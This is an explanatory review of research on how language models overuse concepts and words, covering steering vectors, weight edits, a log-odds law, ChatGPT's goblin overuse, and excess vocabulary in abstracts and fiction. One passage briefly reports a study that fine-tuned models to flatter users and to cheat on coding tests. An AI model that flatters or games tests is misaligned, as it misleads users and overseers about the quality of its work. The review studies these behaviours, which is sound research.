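Toxicity fell a long way before perplexity rose much. But perplexity was computed on the generated text using GPT-2 large, and dull or repetitive text can have low perplexity. One of the published samples is just the question "What's on your mind?" written twice. Perplexity rose more in the main test on the smallest GPT-2, from 25.5 to 36.9, while the share of prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 52.0% to 12.9%.

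Han and colleagues also tried adding a learned amount to each token's logit, regardless of context. On GPT-2 large, this left 15.4% of prompts with a toxic continuation, compared with 8.9% for LM-Steer. Much of the improvement may therefore come from making certain words less likely in every context.

Human raters noticed less of a difference. They judged LM-Steer's text less toxic than GPT-2's in 24.5% of comparisons and more toxic in 19.0%, with ties in the rest. With four raters and 50 pairs of texts, that is about 49 judgements against 38, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

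The paper also proves that a change of style is equivalent to a linear transformation of word vectors. The proof assumes that text comes from a simple chain of hidden states and that probabilities are dot products without a softmax, so it is better as motivation than as a description of GPT-2. Since GPT-2's training data contain toxic text, lower toxicity after the edit doesn't imply that the original output vectors misrepresented the corpus.

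### Editing a single fact

Other methods change a stored fact, for example so that a model names Steve Jobs as the founder of Microsoft. One of them, ROME, edits a weight matrix W in a single layer. It takes the input k that represents "Microsoft" at that layer and searches for an output v that would make the model answer "Steve Jobs". It then changes W so that k produces exactly v. For any other input k′, the layer's output changes by

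(v − Wk) × (k·C⁻¹k′) / (k·C⁻¹k),

where C is a matrix describing how inputs to the layer usually vary. The more k′ resembles k by this measure, the more of the edit it receives.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, measured how often the new answer appears where it doesn't belong. The table gives the new answer's average probability in GPT-J over many edits, with an example of each type of question. MEMIT is a method related to ROME that spreads the change over several layers.

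| Type of question | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same subject: "When was Microsoft founded?" | 0.63% | 54.15% | 33.45% | 37.5% |
| Two steps: "Which university did the founder of Microsoft attend?" | 0.27% | 41.03% | 25.80% | 42.51% |
| Other subject: "Who is the founder of Amazon?" | 0.31% | 2.51% | 0.95% | 56.46% |

ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in 99.9% of direct tests and 99.3% of paraphrases. But it also multiplied the odds of the new answer by about 190 on other questions about the same subject, and by about 8 on questions about other subjects. The formula explains this difference, because any question about Microsoft gives the edited layer nearly the same input. On other questions about the same subject, the correct answer's probability fell from 6.95% to 1.80%.

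These edits show that an overly strong association in the weights can make a model badly overuse a name. Ordinary training probably does not often produce such an extreme case. ROME fits one statement, whereas a training corpus contains many sentences about Microsoft in which "Steve Jobs" would be wrong, and each of them lowers the probability of that name. Consistent with this, the problem shrank when Zhang and colleagues added other facts about the subject to the editing data. They also trained the edit to imitate an unedited model that had the new fact in its prompt. With ROME, this lowered the figure from 54.15% to 10.18%, while the success rate on paraphrases fell only to 96.3%.

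Stronger editing can also worsen a model's output on unrelated text. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) reports that applying MEMIT four times instead of once raised accuracy on the new facts from 69% to 100%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 32% to 22%, and perplexity, which was 54.7 before any editing, rose from 61.7 to 70.0. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) concludes that existing methods preserve a model's general abilities for a few dozen edits at most.

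### Adding a concept's direction to the weights

Recent methods write a concept vector into the weights instead of adding it while the model runs. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, start from a layer's concept vector for a behaviour, such as refusal. If v is that vector rescaled to length one, the edit to an attention head or neuron with weights W is

ΔW = λ v kᵀ, where k is Wᵀv rescaled to length one.

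For any input, this multiplies the component's output along v by 1 + λ/|Wᵀv| and leaves its output in all other directions unchanged. Subspace projection instead multiplies the output along v by zero. The size and sign of λ depend on how closely the component's average output aligns with v. The method strengthens components that usually push towards the behaviour, weakens those that usually push against it, and skips those with little alignment.

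Sun and colleagues compared this edit with adding concept vectors at run time, at equal performance on unrelated tasks. The edit beat the strongest alternative by 17.2% on refusing harmful requests (tested on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B) and by 9.8% on giving a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one (tested on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B). For both behaviours, most of the edits were to a few attention heads. Choosing where to edit therefore seems to reduce side effects, although the researchers also tuned the edit's settings for the target behaviour.

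*Steer2Edit* needs no training, whereas Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, fine-tuned part of one layer towards a concept and multiplied the resulting weight change by a factor m. They measured the effect with pairs of opposite answers. Suppose a model gives a favourable restaurant review a probability of 2% and a matching unfavourable one 1%. The log of their ratio, which the paper calls preference, is log 2, or 0.69. The log odds of producing either one, which it calls utility, are log(0.03/0.97), or −3.5. If a strong edit changes the probabilities to 0.9% and 0.1%, preference rises to 2.2 because the favourable review is now nine times as likely as the unfavourable one, but utility falls to −4.6 because the model is less likely to write either.

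In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, preference rose roughly linearly with the edit strength m when m was small, then levelled off. Utility was highest near m = 0 and fell as the edit grew stronger in either direction. Weight changes and vectors added at run time followed similar curves, so editing the weights doesn't by itself avoid the trade-off between preference and utility. The utility measure is strict, though, because any sensible review other than the two test sentences counts as a failure.

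*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can reproduce a prompt's effect on a transformer, and combines such updates into a reusable change to the weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose parameters include a learned direction for each concept, but the model is steered by adding these directions at run time.

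### Two repairs of the same fault

An edit can also fix a fault that ordinary training produced. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, often repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Takehi and colleagues (2026) gave its weights to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which traced the loops to one direction that two layers add to the hidden state. Subtracting this direction from 0.016% of the weights reduced the share of answers that hit the limit from 93.0% to 33.1%. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

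In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% without editing that direction. Claude's edits all acted at the output, rescaling the final normalisation (which has the same effect as raising the temperature) and the logits of "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker. Rescaling the normalisation alone raised the score to only about 21–22%, so rescaling the two logits also contributed. No edit helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

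The two edits changed different parts of the same model, and both greatly improved it. The repetition could have come from the internal direction, with Kundu's output edits compensating for it, or from the output stage, with the internal edit compensating. Fixing a skew by changing a vector therefore doesn't prove that the vector caused it.

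## Adding concept vectors during generation

Steering changes a concept's strength without editing any weights. Researchers can add larger or smaller multiples of a concept vector and directly measure how much the output changes.

### Making the vector

Bigelow and colleagues made most of their vectors from sets of questions that ask whether a statement is something the model would say. In each set, either "Yes" or "No" fits a particular trait. They gave the model questions followed by one of these answers and recorded the hidden state at the last token in one layer. The vector d is the average hidden state for the answer that fits the trait minus the average for the other answer.

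They steered the model by replacing the hidden state v in that layer with v + m·d, where d is the concept vector and m is the strength. Setting m to 1 adds the vector at its original length, and setting it to −1 subtracts it. "Yes" fits the trait in half of the questions and "No" in the other half, so a vector that only promoted the word "Yes" wouldn't raise the average probability of the fitting answer.

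### The log-odds law

Their account starts from Bayes' rule. The log odds that the trait applies to the model's answers equal the log prior odds plus the evidence from the examples in the prompt. The log prior odds describe the model's tendency before it reads any examples.

Earlier studies found diminishing returns from additional examples, so Bigelow and colleagues assume that the n-th example adds an amount of evidence proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0 and 1. The second term, which sums these amounts over N examples, is then roughly g·N^(1−α), where g is a constant. It would grow in proportion to N if every example added the same amount.

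For the effect of steering, they assume that the hidden state is a sum of concept directions at nearly right angles to one another. They also assume that the log odds of the trait are a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights parallel to d. Adding m·d then adds m times the dot product of the weights with d. That dot product, a, is the same for every text. The full law is

log odds = a·m + b + g·N^(1−α).

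| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | steering strength, chosen by the researcher |
| a | how much one unit of strength adds to the log odds |
| b | log odds with no steering and no examples |
| N | number of examples in the prompt |
| g | evidence from a single example |
| α | how quickly further examples lose value (0 means they don't) |

A concept with a probability of 1% has log odds of −4.6. If steering adds 4.6, the log odds become zero and the probability rises to 50%. If it adds 9.2, the probability rises to 99%. With a = 2.3, these shifts require steering strengths of 2 and 4. Adding 4.6 has a much less visible effect on a rarer concept, since it raises a probability of 0.01% only to 1%.

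Examples and steering can replace each other. With g = 1 and α = 0.5, the concept at 1% needs about 21 examples to reach 50% without steering. If steering adds 2.3, about 5 examples are enough. In general, the number needed is

N* = (−(a·m + b)/g)^(1/(1−α)).

Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change in the concept's prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Evidence that is always present would have the same effect, so the formula alone is not enough to distinguish it from a changed prior.

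### Tests of the law

They tested the law on chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with five traits that these models rarely show by default. The prompts contained 0 to 128 examples, all answered in line with the trait. For each combination of strength and number of examples, they averaged the probability of the fitting answer over 100 random prompts. They then fitted a, b, g and α to 725 of these averages for each trait and model.

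To check the fit, they left out two or three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and measured probabilities, averaged over the five traits, was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 in Gemma. The correlation between the predicted and measured numbers of examples needed to reach 50% was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen.

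That is a very good fit for a formula with four free numbers, but the test is easier than it sounds. The strengths between −1 and 1 were only 0.1 apart, so the formula mostly had to fill small gaps between known results. The probabilities also level off near 100% when the prompt contains many examples, and other S-shaped curves would probably correlate highly with such data too.

The law also worked for traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science or music. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, perhaps because the probabilities started high and had less room to vary.

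In another task, the model had to label sentences from financial news as positive, neutral or negative. The examples in the prompt swapped the meanings of the three labels, so good news might be labelled "neutral". The steering vector was the difference between the hidden states for the new labelling and for the usual one. The model needed many more examples to learn the new labels, but the law's predictions still had a correlation of 0.96 with its answers. So the law also applies beyond personality traits and yes/no answers.

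### Where the law fails

In Llama-3.1-8B, the law held at strengths from −3 to 3 for three of the five traits, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At larger strengths, the probability of the fitting answer moved towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a result that could explain this. A transformer normalises its hidden state before scoring tokens, so when the added vector is extremely long, the original state has almost no effect on the result. For example, if two prompts have hidden states (3, 4) and (−3, 4), adding (100, 0) to both and rescaling to length one makes both about (1, 0.04). The logits then depend almost entirely on the added vector. A model that gave the same answer to every question would fit the trait in exactly half of them, which is the 50% that Bigelow and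 colleagues observed.

Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and they used layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B, layer 14 in Qwen and layer 20 in Gemma. Steering had no clear effect in a fourth model, phi-4-mini. They suggest that this model may represent the traits non-linearly or hardly at all, or that their way of making vectors doesn't suit it.

Bigelow and colleagues also made vectors from prompts that already contained examples. These vectors were longer than the ordinary ones but had less effect when rescaled to the same length. The researchers have no explanation for this result, but it is another reason not to treat a concept vector's length as a measure of the concept's influence.

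### The starting tendency and corpus frequency

The constant b is the part of the law most relevant to the question of proportion, but Bigelow and colleagues estimate it from the model's answers and don't compare it with corpus frequency. They chose some of the traits because later training suppresses them, so b could be far from the value implied by the corpus even if the original training had been perfect.

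The law does provide a way to make such a comparison. Suppose the reference frequency of a trait is 80%, but the model shows it 90% of the time. The log odds are 1.39 and 2.20, so b is too high by 0.81. If a = 2, steering with m = −0.41 lowers the trait's frequency to 80%.

As with the two repairs of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a successful correction doesn't reveal the cause. b would be 0.81 too high if every hidden state contained an extra 0.41·d, or if the hidden states were right and a later layer always added 0.81 to the log odds.

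### Adding a vector once or at every position

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of steering lasts as the prompt grows. Their prompts listed tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and they measured the probability the model gave to heads on the next toss. Their steering vector was the difference between hidden states for lists with 75% heads and lists with 25% heads.

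They added this vector only at the last 4 or 16 positions of a list. In the two smaller models, this changed the prediction about as much as the corresponding change in the tosses would have. They then put sixteen new tosses in the prompt. At most 12% of the steered effect remained in Llama-3.1-8B, and at most 24% in Qwen3-8B. With real lists, 42% and 43% of the original difference remained. A neutral passage of the same length, about a town library, left the steered effect in place, so the new tosses caused the drop.

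Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently from the other two models. With the vector added at 16 positions, it kept 40% of the effect, compared with 29% for real lists. This might be because three quarters of its layers use a running state instead of ordinary attention, but it is also newer and larger than the other two.

A vector applied at every position adds a constant to the log odds, as the law describes. Further text can outweigh that constant but doesn't remove it. A skew stored in a model's weights is also present at every position, so steering at every position is probably the better way to represent it.

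Li and colleagues could change a model's prediction more easily than they could change how much new tosses shifted it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a list of 64 tosses had as much influence on later predictions as 17 new tosses. They took the difference between the hidden states for lists of 64 tosses and lists of 8, and added it to the hidden state for a short list. The short list still had only as much influence as 3 to 5 new tosses. Some properties of what a model has read may therefore have no direction that researchers can add.

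### Which words steering promotes

Taimeskhanov and colleagues relate steering to frequencies in the training data. They study a simplified model that gives every next token exactly its training probability in every context. They make the vector from contexts that show a concept and an equal number that don't. For each token, let M be the average log probability of that token in the first group minus its average in the second. Steering then changes the probabilities by a simple rule:

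steered probability is proportional to original probability × e^(m·M).

This is because each logit in this model equals the token's log probability plus a constant for the context. The vector adds the difference between average logits, and the constants cancel in the softmax.

Suppose joyful texts continue with "day" 77% of the time, "happy" 18% and "ecstatic" 5%, while other texts continue with them 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. Steering towards joy after one of the other texts gives these probabilities:

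| Strength m | "day" | "happy" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 77% | 18% | 5% |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% |
| 3 | 22% | 28% | 49% |
| 5 | 1% | 8% | 90% |

At a strength of 1, the model reproduces the word frequencies of joyful text. At higher strengths it overshoots them, and "ecstatic" eventually becomes more likely than "happy". This is because "ecstatic", though rare everywhere, is five times as common in joyful text as elsewhere. "Happy" is only twice as common in joyful text, so its probability rises at first and then falls. Overly strong steering can therefore make a model badly overuse a rare word even when all its original probabilities are correct.

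They prove that most tokens rise and then fall in this way, assuming each token belongs to a single concept. They found the same pattern in eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. At high strength, steering towards joy put "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most probable tokens, and steering towards mathematics did the same for "algebra" and "Pythagorean". The exact rule is less reliable in these models, because the researchers usually added the vector in a middle layer. The tokens that came to dominate generally had the most extreme M only when the researchers steered at the last layer.

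### A test for general excess

In the simplified model, steering in either direction increases the loss, by about m²/2 times the average variance of M when m is small. The increase has no term proportional to m because the model's probabilities are already right. Steering slightly up and down therefore tests for a general excess, much as weakening the frequency bias did in GPT-2. If a model has such an excess, a small negative m lowers its loss.

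Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the loss on a million tokens of web text. For concepts including joy, mathematics and medicine, the loss in every model was lowest near m = 0 and rose on both sides. This is evidence against a large general excess or shortage of these concepts.

It doesn't rule out a small one. In the example with "ecstatic", a strength of 0.1 raises the loss by only about 0.0004, so a slightly misplaced minimum would be hard to see on a graph. An excess on one kind of prompt and a shortage on another could also cancel out in an average over all web text. And the test text wasn't the models' own training data.

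### Variation from prompt to prompt

Bigelow and colleagues fitted their law to averages, and individual prompts vary far more. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. They measured the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. On about a third of the prompts, steering lowered this difference instead of raising it. This share ranged from 3% for the best set of questions to 50% for the worst.

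If the changes followed a bell curve and a third of them had the wrong sign, their standard deviation would be about 2.3 times their average. So the value of a in the log-odds law can describe a group of prompts well but predict the change for any single prompt poorly.

They also made vectors for each trait from seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds worked about equally well on average, but the vectors often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This is a serious problem for any claim that a concept's vector is too strong, because two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects on the same trait, and a hidden state could contain a lot of one and little of the other.

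Steering was more reliable when the differences between the hidden states for answers that fit the behaviour and those for answers that didn't pointed in similar directions across all the examples. It also helped when the two sets of hidden states overlapped little along the vector. Braun (2026) concludes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that steering fails when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

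*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the separation between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2% of the variation in steering success across 50 behaviours. This seems to conflict with the result from Braun and colleagues, but both can be right because they measured separation differently. The 2025 paper used the size of the gap between the two groups, while Braun and colleagues also took into account the spread within each group. A gap of 2 separates the groups well if the spread is 0.5 and hardly at all if it is 5.

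Other forms of steering are also unreliable. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse. None of the three methods adds a difference of averages for a concept, so this is only indirect evidence about concept vectors. But it suggests that success in a few models, such as the four that fit the log-odds law, may not carry over to others.

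### Effects on other concepts

Steering towards one concept often changes others. In *Stories in Space* (May 2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate each story from 0 to 10 for six emotions after every sentence. Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. Emotions with similar patterns of ratings tended to move together, and the distance between two emotions correlated with the effect of steering at 0.65. For story genres, the correlation was 0.42.

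Some of this may come from the way researchers make the vectors. Suppose 30% of the sad texts are also angry, but only 10% of the others are. The difference between the two groups' averages then contains the full direction for sadness plus 0.2 times the direction for anger. Steering with that difference would raise anger even if the model kept the two emotions completely separate. The experiment also measured how the model rates a story, so it doesn't show that a model steered towards sadness writes angrier text.

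The same study compared these vectors with the weights of linear readouts trained to predict the ratings. Adding the readout weights in a single layer had no lasting effect because later layers undid the change, so the study had to add them in seven layers. Vectors from differences of averages worked when added in just one layer and affected other concepts less, but their greatest effect on the intended concept was also smaller.

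Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes similar side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet. The researchers steered with 29 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them related to social bias or politics. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs raised it by only 3.9.

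These results show that it is unsafe to infer what a feature does from the texts in which it is active. They don't necessarily show a fault in the vectors, since prompts had similar side effects. The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) reports that the model chose the answer against immigration 16% of the time after an instruction to support abortion rights in general, and 51% of the time after an instruction to oppose abortion in general. Opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often go together in what people write, so a model that had learned its data well would also link them.

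Steering reduced bias in some cases. Raising a feature for balanced views to a strength of 5 lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. A feature for neutrality also lowered the bias scores but slightly reduced accuracy. Anthropic took only ten samples for each question, so small differences may be noise.

A lower bias score can also be misleading. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering to reduce social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs before fine-tuning, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs afterwards. The overall scores did not show this difference.

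### Loss of fluency and relevance

Strong steering makes text worse, as permanent edits do. In Claude 3 Sonnet, accuracy on general knowledge and medical questions changed little at strengths from −5 to 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, but the unit of strength is specific to this experiment, so these limits don't apply to m in other studies.

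Automatic measures of steering can miss the decline. Taimeskhanov and colleagues had another language model judge whether generated text expressed the concept. They told it that any related word was enough, even in a sentence that made no sense, so a string of words about joy counts as a success when the concept is joy.

Durmus et al. give an example of steering making a model's output less relevant. They asked the model to complete a sentence about asking a nurse a question, and steered with the gender bias feature. Without steering, the model offered several completions, some with "she" and one with "he". At a strength of 5, it gave a single completion with "she" and explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it discussed the number of men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. A pronoun count at that strength would measure the change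 of subject as much as any change in how the model associates nurses with women.

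## Overused words in deployed systems

The overuse people notice in chatbots usually involves particular words and phrases, such as "delve", the name "Elara" and, in ChatGPT, goblins. These models are trained further after learning from the original corpus, so that corpus is only one of several influences on their word choice.

### Goblins in ChatGPT

The best-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to check for them too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

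GPT-5.4 brought an even bigger increase, and a second investigation traced many of the goblin mentions to "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. The personality's prompt described a playful, nerdy mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as any other response, since (66.7/2.5) / (33.3/97.5) ≈ 78.

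OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs with those words. This reward applied only under the Nerdy prompt, but as mentions rose under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it.

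Model outputs can also become example answers for later training, and OpenAI believes this reinforced its models' overuse of certain words. It found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" in the examples for GPT-5.5, and identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as other overused words.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction against them to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool.

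### How far the reward explains the goblins

Even a weak preference for a word in the reward can have this effect. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal model multiplies each response's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 100%. If responses with "goblin" earn an extra reward of β, their odds rise by 172% (a factor of e, or about 2.72). OpenAI's account doesn't include its settings, but a rise of this size doesn't require faulty vectors.

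The reward alone doesn't explain the spread to other prompts. In the ideal solution, each prompt has its own probabilities, so a reward that applies only under the Nerdy prompt leaves the others unchanged. Training must therefore have altered something the prompts share.

Adding a constant to a rare word's log odds multiplies its probability by about the same factor, however rare the word was to begin with. A change in the output vector for "goblin" could cause such a shift, as could a stronger push towards playful language in the hidden state.

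Growth by the same factor in both rates can't have created the 78-fold gap, because it leaves their ratio unchanged. The Nerdy prompt itself probably accounts for much of the gap, and people who choose that personality may also ask about different things. But the prompt can't be the only cause of the overuse of "goblin", because GPT-5.5 overused the word without it. Decoding is an unlikely cause, because a lower temperature makes a word rarer unless it is already among the most probable choices.

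OpenAI has good evidence that the reward contributed, but weaker evidence that reused outputs did. Finding goblins in the training examples doesn't show how much those examples mattered, and OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data in the same fix, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The 175% figure also compares ChatGPT with earlier models, not with the training corpus. If those models used "goblin" too rarely, an increase could have brought the word closer to its reference frequency. The account includes no measurement of a concept vector, so it provides no direct evidence that the vector for "goblin" or playfulness was out of proportion to its training frequency.

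### Goblins in open models

The case has prompted some interpretability work. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied why a habit learned under one prompt spreads to others. They used a language model to write answers that always included the word "goblin", then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on those answers, using one of 15 system prompts each time. They repeated this for three other behaviours, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, producing 120 fine-tuned models.

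Before the fine-tuning, they computed a persona vector for each prompt by averaging the hidden states at the end of the input over 10,000 web texts. They then measured how far each vector's direction was from that of the default prompt's vector. The habit stayed more confined to its training prompt when this distance was greater. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

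After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under others. When Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's default behaviour, the rates were 61% and 4.5%.

They also replaced the fine-tuned models' hidden states with those of the original model, one layer at a time. In models where the habit had stayed narrow, replacing the hidden states at the system prompt made goblins much rarer. In the helpful-assistant model, the replacement worked at the tokens that open the assistant's answer, which are the same for every prompt. The replacement did not change the output vectors, so much of the habit must have depended on the hidden states.

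In one result, the goblin habit stayed mostly confined to a prompt called "Playful Mentor", which sounds much like Nerdy, with a gap of 61.9 percentage points between that prompt and the others. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's result, but they may be compatible, because a gap in points can be large even when both rates grow proportionally. If goblins went from 10% to 27.5% of Nerdy responses and from 0.13% to 0.35% of the rest, both rates would have grown about 2.7-fold, and the gap would be 27 points.

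These models learned the habit from example answers rather than a reward. The persona vectors also represent the effect of a prompt, not the concept of a goblin. The study is therefore better evidence about how a habit spreads than about whether any concept is represented too strongly.

### Excess words in scientific abstracts

In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked for words that suddenly became common in 15.1 million abstracts published from 2010 to 2024. They estimated the share of 2024 abstracts expected to contain each word by extending its 2021–2022 trend in a straight line, then compared that with the actual share. "Delves" was 28 times as common as expected, "underscores" 13.8 times and "showcasing" 10.7 times.

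Almost all the excess words in 2024 were style words, whereas most excess words during the pandemic, such as "remdesivir", had concerned the subject of the research. Kobak and colleagues combined groups of style words to estimate that language models had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

The ratio for "delves" covers all abstracts, so the ratio in the processed ones must be higher. If a share f of abstracts went through a model and the others used the word at the expected rate, the ratio in the processed abstracts is

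1 + (28 − 1)/f.

This gives about 200 if f is 13.5% and 91 if f is 30%. Kobak and colleagues think the true share may be above 30%.

Some of the excess may come from people who picked up the words from chatbots. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation, screened to exclude scripted speech. Use of words that ChatGPT favours, including "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. In an experiment with 496 people, a brief conversation with a chatbot led participants to adopt its words. Kobak and colleagues expect human imitation to have a much smaller and slower effect than direct use of chatbots, but imitation still makes recent human text a less reliable baseline.

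Word counts from published text can't show why a model favours certain words. The counts also depend on what writers ask the model to do and which of its suggestions they keep.

### Preference training and word choice

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for the cause by comparing Llama 3.2 3B before and after its later training, which included training on preferences. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest.

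| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 84 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 49 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 29 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 | 27 |

The original second halves provide matched reference data. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did.

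The ratios in the table are an unreliable measure of overuse. A rate of 0.6 per million in Base's 2.3 million words means only one or two occurrences. "Radar" is in the table because several abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on topic.

Base may also use some words too rarely. Juzek and Ward's earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) gives rates for "underscore", "underscores" and "underscoring" in 2020 that add up to 14.6 per million words of scientific text. Instruct uses the verb at most about nine times as often as those 2020 texts, not 29 times, and Base uses it less than a third as often as they do.

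Base doesn't overuse "underscore". It should if the original training had left the word with a vector that caused overuse, so the later training is the more likely source. This agrees with the earlier study, which found no evidence that architecture, decoding or the raw training data were responsible, according to the summary in *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026). But the later training also included example answers and safety training. Juzek and Ward know of no evidence that these promote particular words, though example answers that already contained the words could have done so.

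They therefore tested whether people prefer the words that Instruct favours. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and chose 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of these words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half for inattention or very fast answers. In the remaining 4,039 ratings, raters preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

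Juzek and Ward report this preference as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between raters and between pairs. Its estimate is again 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the preference is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%. The very small p-value they report for this estimate comes from comparing it with zero. Raters preferred the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out to raters and put them off.

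A slight preference can still have a considerable effect after training. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 correspond to a reward difference of 0.096. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the formula used for the goblins multiplies the odds of the preferred version by e^0.96, or about 2.6. This is well short of a ninefold or 29-fold increase, but real raters may have had stronger preferences, or β may have been lower.

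Preference training doesn't always lead to overuse. *Not X, but When* (2026) examines a Mandarin construction similar to "not X but Y" in answers to 1,061 prompts. Human text contained it 0.94 times per 10,000 characters, and commercial models used it between 2.4 and 8.7 times. Ten of twelve open models, including versions trained on example answers and on preferences, stayed below 0.5. The overuse must therefore depend on which answers and preferences a developer uses, or on some other difference between these models.

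### Names and stock phrases in fiction

The most extreme ratios come from fiction. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each of several models and compared word frequencies with those in human text. Gemma 3 12B wrote "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do. With small words ignored, the sequence "heart", "hammered", "ribs" was 1,192 times as common. Sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were up to 6.3 times as common as in human writing.

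Paech and colleagues compared phrase frequencies with those in Reddit stories and Project Gutenberg books, which are a reasonable match. For single words, however, they used general word frequencies, and stories contain far more invented names than most text does. A name also recurs once a model has chosen it, so a single choice can add twenty occurrences to the count. Even if these effects together inflated the ratio a hundredfold, "Elara" would still be 855 times too common.

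Decoding could add to the excess here, because "Elara" may well be the model's most probable name. If it has a probability of 30% and seven other names have 10% each, a temperature of 0.7 raises it to 41%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%. The prompt matters too, since a request for a story creates many places where a name fits. Neither effect explains why the model gives "Elara" a higher probability than other names. The difference could come from rewards, example answers or the original training, and *Antislop* doesn't compare models before and after each stage.

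Paech and colleagues developed two ways to suppress such patterns. The first works during generation. When a banned phrase appears, the program goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the chosen strength, and samples again. With s = 0.4, this removed about 90% of the banned patterns from ordinary writing but still allowed them when a prompt asked for them.

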